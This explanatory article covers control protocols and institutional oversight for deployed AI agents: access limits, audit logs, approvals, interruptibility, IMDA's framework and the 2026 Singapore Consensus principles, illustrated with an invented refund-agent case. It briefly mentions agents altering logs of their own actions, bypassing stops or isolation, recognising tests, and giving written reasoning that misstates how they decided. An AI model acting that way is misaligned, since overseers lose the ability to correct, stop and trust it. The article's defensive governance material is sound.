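# Control protocols for deployed AI systems and the institutional oversight they support

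## What a control protocol is and how it serves oversight

A control protocol is a set procedure for limiting, checking and responding to what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, so that its actions stay acceptable even if the system makes mistakes or turns out to be untrustworthy. A bank has a simple control protocol if it lets software draft payments but holds every transfer above a fixed sum until an employee approves it. So does a hospital that lets a program read patient files but not change them. Accountants and computer security staff have used such procedures for decades. They matter more for AI now that organisations deploy systems that send messages, change records and spend money. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether with customers or inside the company that built it. The company that deploys a system (the deployer) is often also the one that built it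 (the developer).

A control protocol produces material for people to review, such as requests for approval, logs and warnings. Institutional oversight is the work of people and bodies with assigned duties and authority to watch, question, stop and correct the use of an AI system. That work depends on this material, but it can fail even when the protocol runs as designed, because a warning may go to an inbox nobody reads or to an employee with no power to act on it.

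### What an agent can do and what it may decide

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as files, databases or payment systems. There is no settled definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action as the common features. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because an agent's language model must control the workflow itself. The software runs a loop. The model receives instructions in ordinary language, picks a tool and fills in the details of a request. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the agent reaches a maximum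 number of turns.

How much an agent can do unattended depends on two properties, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, determined by the tools it can use and its permissions on them. An agent that can only read a customer database has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. It depends on how detailed the instructions are and how often a person has to step in.

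An agent can have a large action-space and little autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that runs in the background without supervision and has only a calculator as a tool. It has a great deal of autonomy but little agency, which is the essay's word for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy. A developer can therefore hold a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy, and no one has to supervise less just because models improve.

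A deployer who wants to lower the risk can therefore take tools away or involve people more often. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a mistaken payment, but it also cannot do that part of the job. If the agent must instead ask before each payment, it can still do the job, but this takes staff time and the protection depends on how carefully someone reviews each request.

### Controlling a system and training it to behave well

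Developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and act on the values their makers intend, an aim known as alignment. Control deals with what happens if a model's conduct fails despite that training, much as a shop that takes care to hire honest cashiers still counts the till at night. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, similarly distinguishes alignment, or whether a system tends to act on the intended values, from controllability, or whether people can halt, constrain or redirect it when they need to.

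One objection is that better training will eventually make separate controls unnecessary, because models will absorb safety rules and learn to defer to the people overseeing them. *Position* replies that a model that usually chooses well can still sometimes choose badly. This reply is the stronger argument for now, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still counts alignment in general as an open scientific problem. However, the same report describes the research field of AI control as nascent, and *Position* concedes that stronger controls bring more complicated engineering, new ways to fail and disputes over who may interrupt or override a system. Engineers can work on the first two problems, but the organisation has to settle the disputes over authority.

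Researchers often use the word "control" in a narrow sense. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) defines control measures as mechanisms that constrain a model and limit the harm it can do if testing has failed to reveal that its aims are wrong. Governance documents usually use "controls" more broadly, to include protection against ordinary error, misuse and intrusion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the word this way. Here, "control protocol" also has the broad sense, which covers both a spending cap that catches a misread invoice and a safeguard against a model that hides what it is doing.

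### The main types of control

Access limits determine what an agent can see, use or change. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. It also prefers limits in the surrounding software to limits in the agent's instructions, because blocking a tool is safer than telling the agent not to call it. Access also needs review after launch. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad rights over email, contracts and finance, whose owner reviewed those rights only at the start. An attacker who later compromises one minor tool gains all of those rights.

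Automated checks run while the agent works. Some are fixed rules, such as a maximum payment or a cap on requests per minute. Others use a second model to judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a message is abusive. Still others compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and raise an alert when it deviates. Fixed rules are predictable but catch only the problems that whoever wrote them thought of. Models can catch more but also make mistakes, which is why IMDA advises deployers to add monitoring or human review wherever a limit is not certain to hold.

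At a checkpoint, an agent must wait for a person's approval before it acts. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments, and for unusual behaviour. It also recommends that approval requests be short and state the risk plainly, because long logs and raw data are hard for an approver to decipher. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One practical reason is that an agent told to ask before any consequential action may misjudge which actions are consequential.

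An audit log is a protected record of what an agent did, with what inputs and on whose authority. It needs protection because an agent with wide permissions may be able to alter the evidence of its own actions. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete one. A more common problem is that agents produce long, repetitive records, and the agencies warn that useful signals are hard to extract from them.

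The remaining controls pause an agent or reverse what it has done. Operators can interrupt a task, take the agent offline or restore an earlier version of a file. IMDA suggests that the software refuse an action by default when the approver is unreachable. Some actions cannot be reversed. An agent can rebook a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer. Researchers and developers who met in Singapore in 2026 developed ten design principles along these lines. The European Union's AI Act legally requires logging and human oversight for some systems.

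Some risk remains whatever protective measures a deployer puts in place. IMDA asks organisations to judge whether they can tolerate this residual risk. The six agencies are stricter and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### From control to oversight in five steps

The term "institutional oversight" comes up in earlier work on public administration. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. By "human oversight" he meant a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, as when a judge considers a risk score before releasing a defendant. He proposed making institutional oversight the main safeguard instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human checks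 on it work, and win approval through public review. Here the term also covers what managers, auditors and regulators do after launch.

A control results in this kind of oversight when someone sets a limit, the system records an action, an alert reaches a person with the authority to decide, and that person's decision leads to a remedy.

An invented case shows how the steps depend on one another. An online retailer deploys an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and pays refunds. OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it calls for judgement about exceptions, and advises that large refunds go to a person until people have confidence in the agent. The six agencies, however, advise keeping agents to low-risk work, so the retailer tries to satisfy both by keeping the sums small. The agent may pay up to $100 on its own, and only to the card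 that paid for the order. Larger refunds wait for an employee. The software records every payment in an audit log with the order number, the amount, the message that prompted it and the rule that allowed it. Refunds normally run at about $1,000 an hour. If they pass $3,000 in any hour, the duty manager gets a message on her phone, and she can cut the agent off from the payment system.

At nine on a Saturday morning, a courier firm's computer starts resending old notices of damaged parcels. The agent treats each notice as a new claim and refunds 40 orders an hour for a second time, at an average of $60 each. Each payment is well below the cap, but together they add $2,400 an hour to the usual $1,000, which triggers the alert after 53 minutes. The duty manager opens the log, sees the same order numbers twice and suspends the agent. On Monday the finance department starts recovering about $2,100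 in duplicate payments, and an engineer adds a check that blocks a second refund on the same order.

Without the limit, the same misreading could cost almost any amount, since the agent could refund a $4,000 order as easily as a $60 one. The alert would disappear too, because its $3,000 threshold is also a limit that someone had to set.

If the retailer keeps no record, the duty manager learns that refunds have more than tripled but cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or a bad batch of goods. Even if she stops the agent, the finance department has no list of payments to recover, and the engineer cannot trace the error to the courier's notices. A partial record may be little better. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a case in which several agents share the work of approving payments and each keeps only part of the log, so nobody can later establish which agent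 caused a wrong payment.

Without an alert, no one opens the log before nine on Monday, though it has accurately recorded duplicate refunds all weekend. By then it lists 1,920 of them, worth $115,200.

Suppose instead that the alert goes out on time, but to a clerk who has no authority over the payment system, and the only engineer who does is away until Monday. The loss is again $115,200. Clear authority can also be missing when two departments both claim it. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent may be doing what its department wants, so the retailer needs to name someone who can decide between them.

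The last step is easy to neglect because the emergency is over by then. If the duty manager suspends the agent and nobody follows up, customers keep the duplicate payments, and the agent returns to service with the same fault, so it can make duplicate payments again the next time the courier resends its notices.

Even with all five steps in place, the person overseeing the agent has to be fit for the task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: causal power, or the ability to change the outcome; epistemic access, or knowledge of what is going on; self-control; and intentions that suit the role. The record and the alert give the duty manager knowledge, and her authority over the payment system gives her causal power. Self-control and suitable intentions have to come from elsewhere, since a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds, for example,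 has a reason to leave the agent running.

The retailer's chain also doesn't detect when the agent wrongly refuses refunds. Spending falls, so no alert goes out, and customers bear the loss. To notice this, the retailer would need a different limit, perhaps on the share of claims refused, and someone customers can complain to.

### Five levels of user involvement

The role that the deployer gives people determines how much of this work they normally do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for an agent's user, ordered from least to most agent autonomy, and illustrates them all with one research task, using the same model and tools. The table applies the roles to the refund agent.

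| Role of the user | Division of the work | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An employee handles the claim and asks the agent to look up the order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The employee takes disputed claims, leaves routine ones to the agent and steps in at will |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent works through the claims and asks how to treat unclear damage |
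| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | The agent pays small refunds and waits for consent above $100 |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent pays every refund, and the employee has only an off-switch |

The essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a refund, that would be the customer, who should not approve the payment. The table therefore treats an employee of the retailer as the user, and a deployer has to make the same substitution wherever outsiders make the initial request.

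The hypothetical retailer uses the approver level. Its employees see only refunds above $100, so they missed the duplicates, and only the hourly alert caught the fault. At the observer level, even large refunds would go out without an employee seeing them. According to the essay, there are few good reasons to go that far. One is that the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Another is evidence that human intervention makes the results worse.

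A level chosen at launch can also go out of date. If the retailer later gave its agent a tool for issuing store credit, the rule about refunds above $100 would not cover that credit. The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings, and that the developer renew the certificate when either changes.

### Automation bias

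Approval works only if the approver checks what they are approving. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. An employee who has approved a thousand correct refunds has good grounds to expect the next one to be correct, and little reason to open the order and check. High volume also limits the time for checking, since someone who approves 300 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

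IMDA suggests using the override rate as a warning sign. This is the share of an agent's proposed actions that human reviewers reject or change. A low rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without looking at them, but a very accurate agent would also produce a low rate. The retailer could tell the two cases apart by having a second employee recheck a sample of approved refunds for plain mistakes, which would show that the reviewers are not reading what they approve.

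Over time, checking an agent's work may make people worse at checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because automation has taken away their practice, people are least prepared for the cases in which their oversight matters most, namely rare events and situations that call for deep familiarity. For example, an employee who has only ever approved an agent's proposals may miss a false claim that a predecessor who spent years settling claims by hand might have recognised at once.

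Green reached a harsher conclusion, that the vast majority of the research available in 2021 suggested people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them. He argued that such policies give false comfort and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a faulty system onto the frontline employees who operate it. His evidence concerned government algorithms, many of which predict things like a defendant's future conduct, where the person checking the score has no right answer to compare it with. A refund is easier to check because the employee can read the order record, but an agent also makes far more decisions in a day than a court does. Under Green's proposal, the retailer would have to test before launch whether employees spending 96 seconds on each refund catch the bad ones. If they did not, the retailer could not use the agent for refunds.

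## Ten design principles in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

The retailer in the refund example chose its controls for one agent and the mistakes the retailer could foresee. In July 2026, the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) set out ten more general principles for managing the risks of AI agents that companies already build and use.

### How the companion report came about

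Both reports came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, attended by more than 100 people from 13 countries. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers, and IMDA staff made up most of the secretariat. The contributors include academics, officials and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei.

The companion report starts with hazards from earlier documents, including guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a report from a Chinese standards committee and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. It matches each hazard with one principle. It then identifies what laws, standards and official guidance require under that principle, and collects examples from technical documentation and research papers of how companies meet it. If several sources independently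 adopted or recommended the same measure, the report treats this as a sign of convergence. Conference participants and other reviewers commented on several drafts.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus presents its findings as exploratory, not as a definitive framework, because there is less agreement about agents than about older AI risks. It does not claim that its list of hazards is complete. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goal, and harm that spreads through society to people with no connection to the agent.

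Convergence among organisations is also weaker evidence that a measure works than a test would be. The sources are less independent than their number suggests. IMDA helped run the meeting, and the companion report cites IMDA's own guidance on agents under six of the ten principles. Company employees contributed to a text that uses their employers' products as examples.

Little public information is available about actual practice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. A developer may have controls it does not publish, but a customer or regulator cannot rely on them.

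### Least privilege

The first hazard is an agent that acquires or uses more capabilities than its task requires. Organisations have traditionally applied least privilege by giving each account fixed permissions. The companion report recommends that an agent's permissions change with the task. The retailer's agent may need to read one order for the few minutes it takes to settle a claim, but it does not need standing access to every order. Anything beyond the task should require new authorisation.

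The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe what can happen when an agent's permissions are broader than its task requires. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. Task-based permissions would have blocked the agent from deleting the logs, because installing a patch does not require that access.

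Isolation limits the damage when permissions turn out to be too wide. The agent runs in a closed environment where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. The companion report cites Anthropic's argument that both restrictions are necessary, since a compromised agent could use open network access to get around limits on files, or open file access to get around limits on the network. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in the active workspace.

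Deployers can undo these limits even if developers build them in. This matters most with open-source agents such as OpenClaw, whose use grew very quickly in early 2026. Huawei's cloud business warned that an OpenClaw agent without isolation runs directly on the host machine with its user's permissions, so an attacker who compromises the agent controls the machine.

Tight permissions leave an overseer with fewer possible causes to investigate after an error. Refused requests can also reveal problems. If a refund agent tries to open the payroll system, someone should find out why, even though the attempt failed.

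### Traceable identity

After a harmful action, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. The companion report recommends that each agent have a unique identifier and its own credentials, the digital keys it uses to log in to other systems. The credentials should cover only certain actions, expire after a set time and be impossible for the agent to pass on.

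Without them, an agent often logs in as its user, and the record shows that an employee paid a refund when it was her agent that did. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, recommends that agents instead prove who they are and on whose behalf they act. A log entry could then show that refund agent 12 made the payment for a named employee, who had authorised it to pay up to $100 until five o'clock. If the agent misbehaves, the employee's manager can cancel its credentials without locking her out of her own account.

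An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can act under its name, so some cloud platforms tie credentials to one running environment, which makes them useless elsewhere. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an attacker instead takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses, so the requests come from the real agent and the logs look legitimate. Narrower permissions would help more in that case than tying credentials to an environment.

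Temporary agents are harder to identify. One agent may create dozens of helpers that each exist for a few seconds, so permanent credentials are impractical. Other agents keep working after the user who authorised them has logged off, and the deployer has to decide whether their authority expires, passes to someone else or needs renewal.

People outside the deploying organisation often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they documented do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. The deployer may still be able to trace such an agent internally, but a supplier who receives its emails may not know that an agent sent them.

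### Auditability

Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, during a task and afterwards. The companion report recommends that developers record the agent's inputs, each tool call and its result, and the plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect these logs and connect them to alerts. If several agents share a task, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep the agents' records consistent.

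Logs should also be tamper-evident, so that changes leave a trace. In a common design, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its contents no longer match the code in entry 501, and an auditor can locate the change. Someone who can rewrite every later entry could still hide the change, so a second party should keep a copy of the latest code.

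This protects existing entries but cannot reveal an action the system never recorded. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent's tools may operate outside its monitoring boundary. A deployer can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's log with records the agent does not produce, such as the bank's list of payments.

Users need a different record from the one engineers need. OpenAI has proposed an action ledger in which users can look up what an agent did for them without approving each step. With a similar record from the retailer, customers could see why the agent had refused their claims and could object. Their objections would expose a kind of error that the spending alert cannot detect.

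### Testing agents and noticing when they change

The next four principles concern how an agent behaves before and after release. Validated deployment addresses the risk of releasing an agent whose weaknesses nobody knows. Developers build realistic tests, deployers set release criteria suited to the agent's autonomy and setting, and outside evaluators verify the results. Deployers can also release the agent in phases. This gives overseers a baseline for later comparison and pre-agreed criteria for withdrawing it. However, the main report warns that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results less convincing.

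Adversarial resilience is an agent's ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks. It is usually measured by red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Developers test the model and the agent. Each deployer has to test its own connections and suppliers, which the developer may never see, and cloud platforms can scan for known vulnerabilities. Overseers learn from the results which weaknesses to fix first, but the results go out of date as agents and attacks change.

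Multi-agent stability deals with failures that arise between agents, even if each one passed its own tests. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a small flaw makes agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. Developers can cap how many agents run at once and how often they may pass a task on, and deployers can test the agents together. An overseer can use the caps to estimate how far one error can spread.

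The last of the four, runtime assurance, covers agents that change after approval, for instance because they store false information in memory and use it in later tasks. Developers build memory checkpoints that an operator can restore. Deployers decide how much deviation from tested behaviour should trigger action. Cloud platforms can give each session a separate environment and clear it afterwards. The companion report says monitoring must run independently of the agent, since an agent with a corrupted memory may report that nothing is wrong. An alert signals to the overseer that the earlier approval may no longer apply.

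### Interruptibility

Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It addresses the hazard that nobody can stop a harmful action, either because no one built a way to or because the agent can bypass it.

A stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is weak. If the duty manager types "stop" into a chat window, the payments end only if the agent reads the message and complies. Cancelling the agent's access to the payment system ends them whatever the agent does. The companion report therefore asks developers to put the controls outside the software in which the agent plans its work.

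Shutting an agent down can be excessive, and staff who have no milder option may hesitate for too long. IBM researchers propose a "containment ladder", in which operators first slow the agent's use of tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases. Deployers have to set the thresholds. An agent that takes dozens of actions a second needs an automatic first response, because the damage may be done before anyone reads the alert.

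Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Suppose an operator stops an agent after it has moved 4,200 of 10,000 customer records to a new database. The records are now split between two databases, and staff may look in the wrong one. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into units that operators can reverse as a whole. If the agent moves the records in batches of 500, the operator can undo the 200 from the unfinished batch and keep the eight complete batches.

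Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs has to reverse the agent's actions when necessary. That may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both, so they should agree by contract who does it. Otherwise the overseer may be able to stop the agent but have no one to restore the records it changed.

### Legibility and human oversight

An agent is auditable if people can reconstruct its actions, and legible if they can understand them. If an agent's reasons are opaque, people cannot question its decisions or judge how far to trust it. Developers can provide a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and results of each tool, and a note on whether the agent followed the deployer's rules. Deployers choose which decisions the software should flag as they happen.

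The overseer gets an account that a busy person can use, but it may be incorrect. The companion report cites research by Anthropic showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. If an agent explains that it paid a refund because the parcel was damaged, the reviewer should still check whether the agent opened the damage report.

The tenth principle, human oversight, addresses high-stakes or irreversible actions taken without meaningful review. Like IMDA, the Singapore Consensus accepts that people cannot approve every step, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, its sensitivity and whether it can be undone. Developers build in a way for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers choose the form of review. Besides its existing approvals and hourly alert, the retailer could have someone check a batch of small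 refunds every Friday and use a second model to pick out odd cases.

OpenAI combined several of these methods in Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's cloud service lets a person change the details of a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. This helps, for example, when a refund is justified but the amount is wrong.

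The 2026 Singapore Consensus also proposes that agents earn more autonomy through good performance. A deployer may measure performance by the override rate, but that rate is also low when reviewers are tired. The deployer could then mistake fatigue for good performance and give the agent more freedom, so it should check outcomes separately before relaxing approvals. AI reviewers do not remove the problem because, as the main report notes, nobody has verified the alignment of the models that oversee other models.

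### Who has to act

The companion report divides responsibility among the developers of models and agents, the deployers, and the cloud platforms that agents run on. The table summarises its guidance. An empty cell means the report assigns no separate duty.

| Principle | Developer | Deployer | Cloud platform or outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Ties permissions to the task | Decides what needs fresh authorisation | Platform supplies isolated environments |
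| Traceable identity | Builds the system that issues credentials | Manages credentials and rechecks them after changes | Platform ties credentials to one environment |
| Auditability | Records inputs, tool use and results | Protects logs and sets up alerts | |
| Validated deployment | Builds realistic tests | Sets release criteria and the level of autonomy | Outside evaluators verify the results |
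| Adversarial resilience | Attacks the model and agent in tests | Tests its own connections and suppliers | Platform scans for vulnerabilities |
| Multi-agent stability | Sets rules for passing on work | Tests the agents together | |
| Runtime assurance | Protects memory and allows a return to earlier states | Sets thresholds for intervention | Platform isolates and clears each session |
| Interruptibility | Builds controls the agent cannot alter | Decides when to intervene | Platform may have to reverse the effects |
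| Legibility | Builds readable explanations | Chooses which decisions to flag | |
| Human oversight | Builds ways to pause and ask | Chooses the form of review | |

Deployers have duties under all ten principles, so a company that buys an agent cannot leave safety to the seller. But it depends on the seller for much of what it needs to fulfill them. If the developer replaces the underlying model without notice, the deployer's tests no longer describe the system in use. The companion report therefore asks model developers to signal material changes.

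This division is only between organisations, so a deployer that adopts all ten principles still has to decide which employee receives each alert and what that person may do about it.

### Why deployers combine several checks

Because every measure can fail, the companion report calls for defence in depth, or several protections in a row. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows the idea from nuclear reactor safety and cybersecurity. It describes an accident in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up disabled two more, leaving only one.

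How much a second check adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions, and an automated filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of them. The filter lets 100 through. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's, the reviewer misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful actions get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the same actions as the filter, all 100 get through, and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

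Most real pairs probably fall in between. If both checks have miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, the share of cases that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.9%, almost double the 1% for independent checks, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The share can fall below 1% if the second check is especially good at catching what the first one misses.

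Independence matters more as more checks are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in one case out of ten, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer.

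Dung and Mai compared techniques for aligning models and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses. One of these weaknesses also applies to controls on deployed agents, because organisations may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. The results do not show how strongly failures of those controls are correlated. But a company that is behind schedule might widen an agent's permissions, shorten reviews and skip a round of tests in the same week, weakening three protections that have no technical connection.

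Similar models are another likely source of shared failures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but it may have the same blind spots as the first. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they documented rely on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Using different models may not prevent shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of one program in three programming languages. The versions still showed substantial common-mode failure, meaning they tended to fail in the same cases. The experiment concerned faulty code, and agents that check one another's actions may do better or worse, but a deployer should not assume that its agents fail independently until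 it has tested them.

In a simple test of whether two checks fail independently, a deployer could run 200 known harmful requests through a copy of the system. If each check misses 20 and the failures are independent, about two requests should get past both. If 12 do, the checks share a weakness. Checks that rely on different information are less likely to share one. The retailer's hourly alert caught the duplicate refunds because it tracked the money paid out and did not use the courier's notices that had misled the agent.

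### When one principle undermines another

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If two independent checks each stop 2% of harmless actions, together they stop almost 4%. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, someone has to deal with 396 false alarms instead of 200.

Logging creates a similar burden. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day with 40 tool calls each produces 20,000 log entries, which would take almost 28 hours to read at five seconds each. Dropping entries would save time but might remove the one that explains an accident. It is better to keep the full log and show reviewers only alerts, a random sample and short summaries. If the agent writes the summaries, a reviewer who reads nothing else sees only what the agent chose to include. Alerts based on fixed rules and a sample of complete records provide some protection against this.

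Approvals can weaken oversight in the same way. The companion report cites Anthropic and Perplexity, which both identify approval fatigue as a weakness, and Microsoft, which holds that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Suppose the employee with 96 seconds for each of 300 refunds catches half of the harmful ones. If software sends her only the 30 riskiest, she has 16 minutes for each and might catch 90% of the harmful ones among them. If those 30 include 80% of all the harmful refunds, she catches 72% overall. If they include only half, she catches 45%, which is worse than before. Microsoft's approach therefore depends on how well the software sorts, and deployers should test this by having someone review a sample of the proposals it let through.

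Even least privilege can add to the burden of approvals if it makes an agent ask before opening each new file. An outright ban on access to the payroll system takes up no one's attention. Isolation also helps, because an agent that can damage only a copy of the data does not need permission for every change. Deployers should use outright bans and isolation wherever they can, and save approvals for actions that the agent must take and that a person can sensibly judge.

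### Which principles are mature

The 2026 Singapore Consensus finds the strongest agreement at the design stage, which covers least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. These principles draw on established security engineering, and developers already have tools for them that work across different systems. Least privilege is among the clearest cases of agreement, as bodies in Singapore, the United States and China all make similar recommendations, but the Consensus notes that it is not yet an enforceable rule in itself. Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act turn parts of auditability, legibility and human oversight into legal duties for high-risk systems.

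Some principles are better established than the methods for meeting them. The companion report counts legibility among the best-established requirements in AI governance, but reports a growing consensus that existing methods of explanation have limited use for agents. Human oversight also has wide support, but approval of individual actions is already proving hard to sustain. Testing and deployment have fewer established practices than the other stages.

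Security among multiple agents and the safety of an agent's supply chain remain research problems. The supply chain includes outside tools, the descriptions an agent uses to select them and the services they connect to. Agents that improve themselves are also difficult to assess, because they may change after the assessment. The Singapore Consensus also leaves open how to price insurance for agents, assign liability for their failures and retire them safely.

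According to the main report, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The companion report also calls for research after deployment on how people use agents, when people change their oversight of agents, and which practices work in real use.

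## Sorting an agent's tasks by risk in Singapore companies

Under the ten principles, each deployer decides which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* suggests how to decide and includes accounts from companies that have done so. The first version came out in January 2026. Version 1.5, released in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added the cases of Dayos, OCBC, MSD and PwC Singapore.

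The framework has four parts. An organisation first assesses the risks of a proposed agent and limits what it can do. It then makes particular people accountable for the agent and decides where a person must approve its actions. Next, it adds technical controls, including tests before launch, a gradual release and monitoring afterwards. Finally, it teaches users what the agent can do, whom to contact when it fails and how to check its work. If monitoring reveals a problem, the organisation returns to the earlier parts, for instance to remove a permission.

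Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI (2026), did not say, but replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review and that it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents. In July another member asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions about people, such as hiring. MDDI (2026) pointed to existing laws, an upcoming act on workplace fairness and guidelines for particular sectors. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards,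 according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

### How the framework rates risk

IMDA treats risk as a function of the likelihood of a failure and its impact, or how severe it would be. Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. It also rises when an outside vendor runs the agent, because the deployer then sees less of what the agent does. Access to outside systems affects both impact and likelihood. An agent connected to the web can leak data or pick up false or hostile content that misleads it.

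Reversibility depends on an action's consequences as well as the action itself. IMDA notes that a change is hard to undo if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An employee can easily delete a mistaken order from a database, but the warehouse may have already shipped the goods.

A task can also be low-risk on one factor and high-risk on another. An agent that emails standard delivery notices follows a fixed procedure and will rarely go wrong, but nobody can recall the emails if it does. The framework gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two companies can rate the same task differently, and a manager who wants to automate a task can rate it as safe. Scoring each type of task before the agent goes live, as Dayos did, at least leaves a record that others can challenge. IMDA adds that some tasks do not need an agent, because an ordinary program with fixed steps would do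 them better.

### Why fixed limits are safer than written instructions

After rating a task's risk, the deployer has to enforce the limits it has set for the agent. IMDA prefers limits built into the surrounding software, especially for high-risk actions, because an agent may ignore or lose track of a written instruction. Instructions also vary with whoever writes them. If ten departments each write their own instruction to be careful with customer data, the company has ten different rules, whereas one access setting applies to every agent. Software can also enforce the order of steps, for example by keeping an address form locked until the agent has checked the customer's identity.

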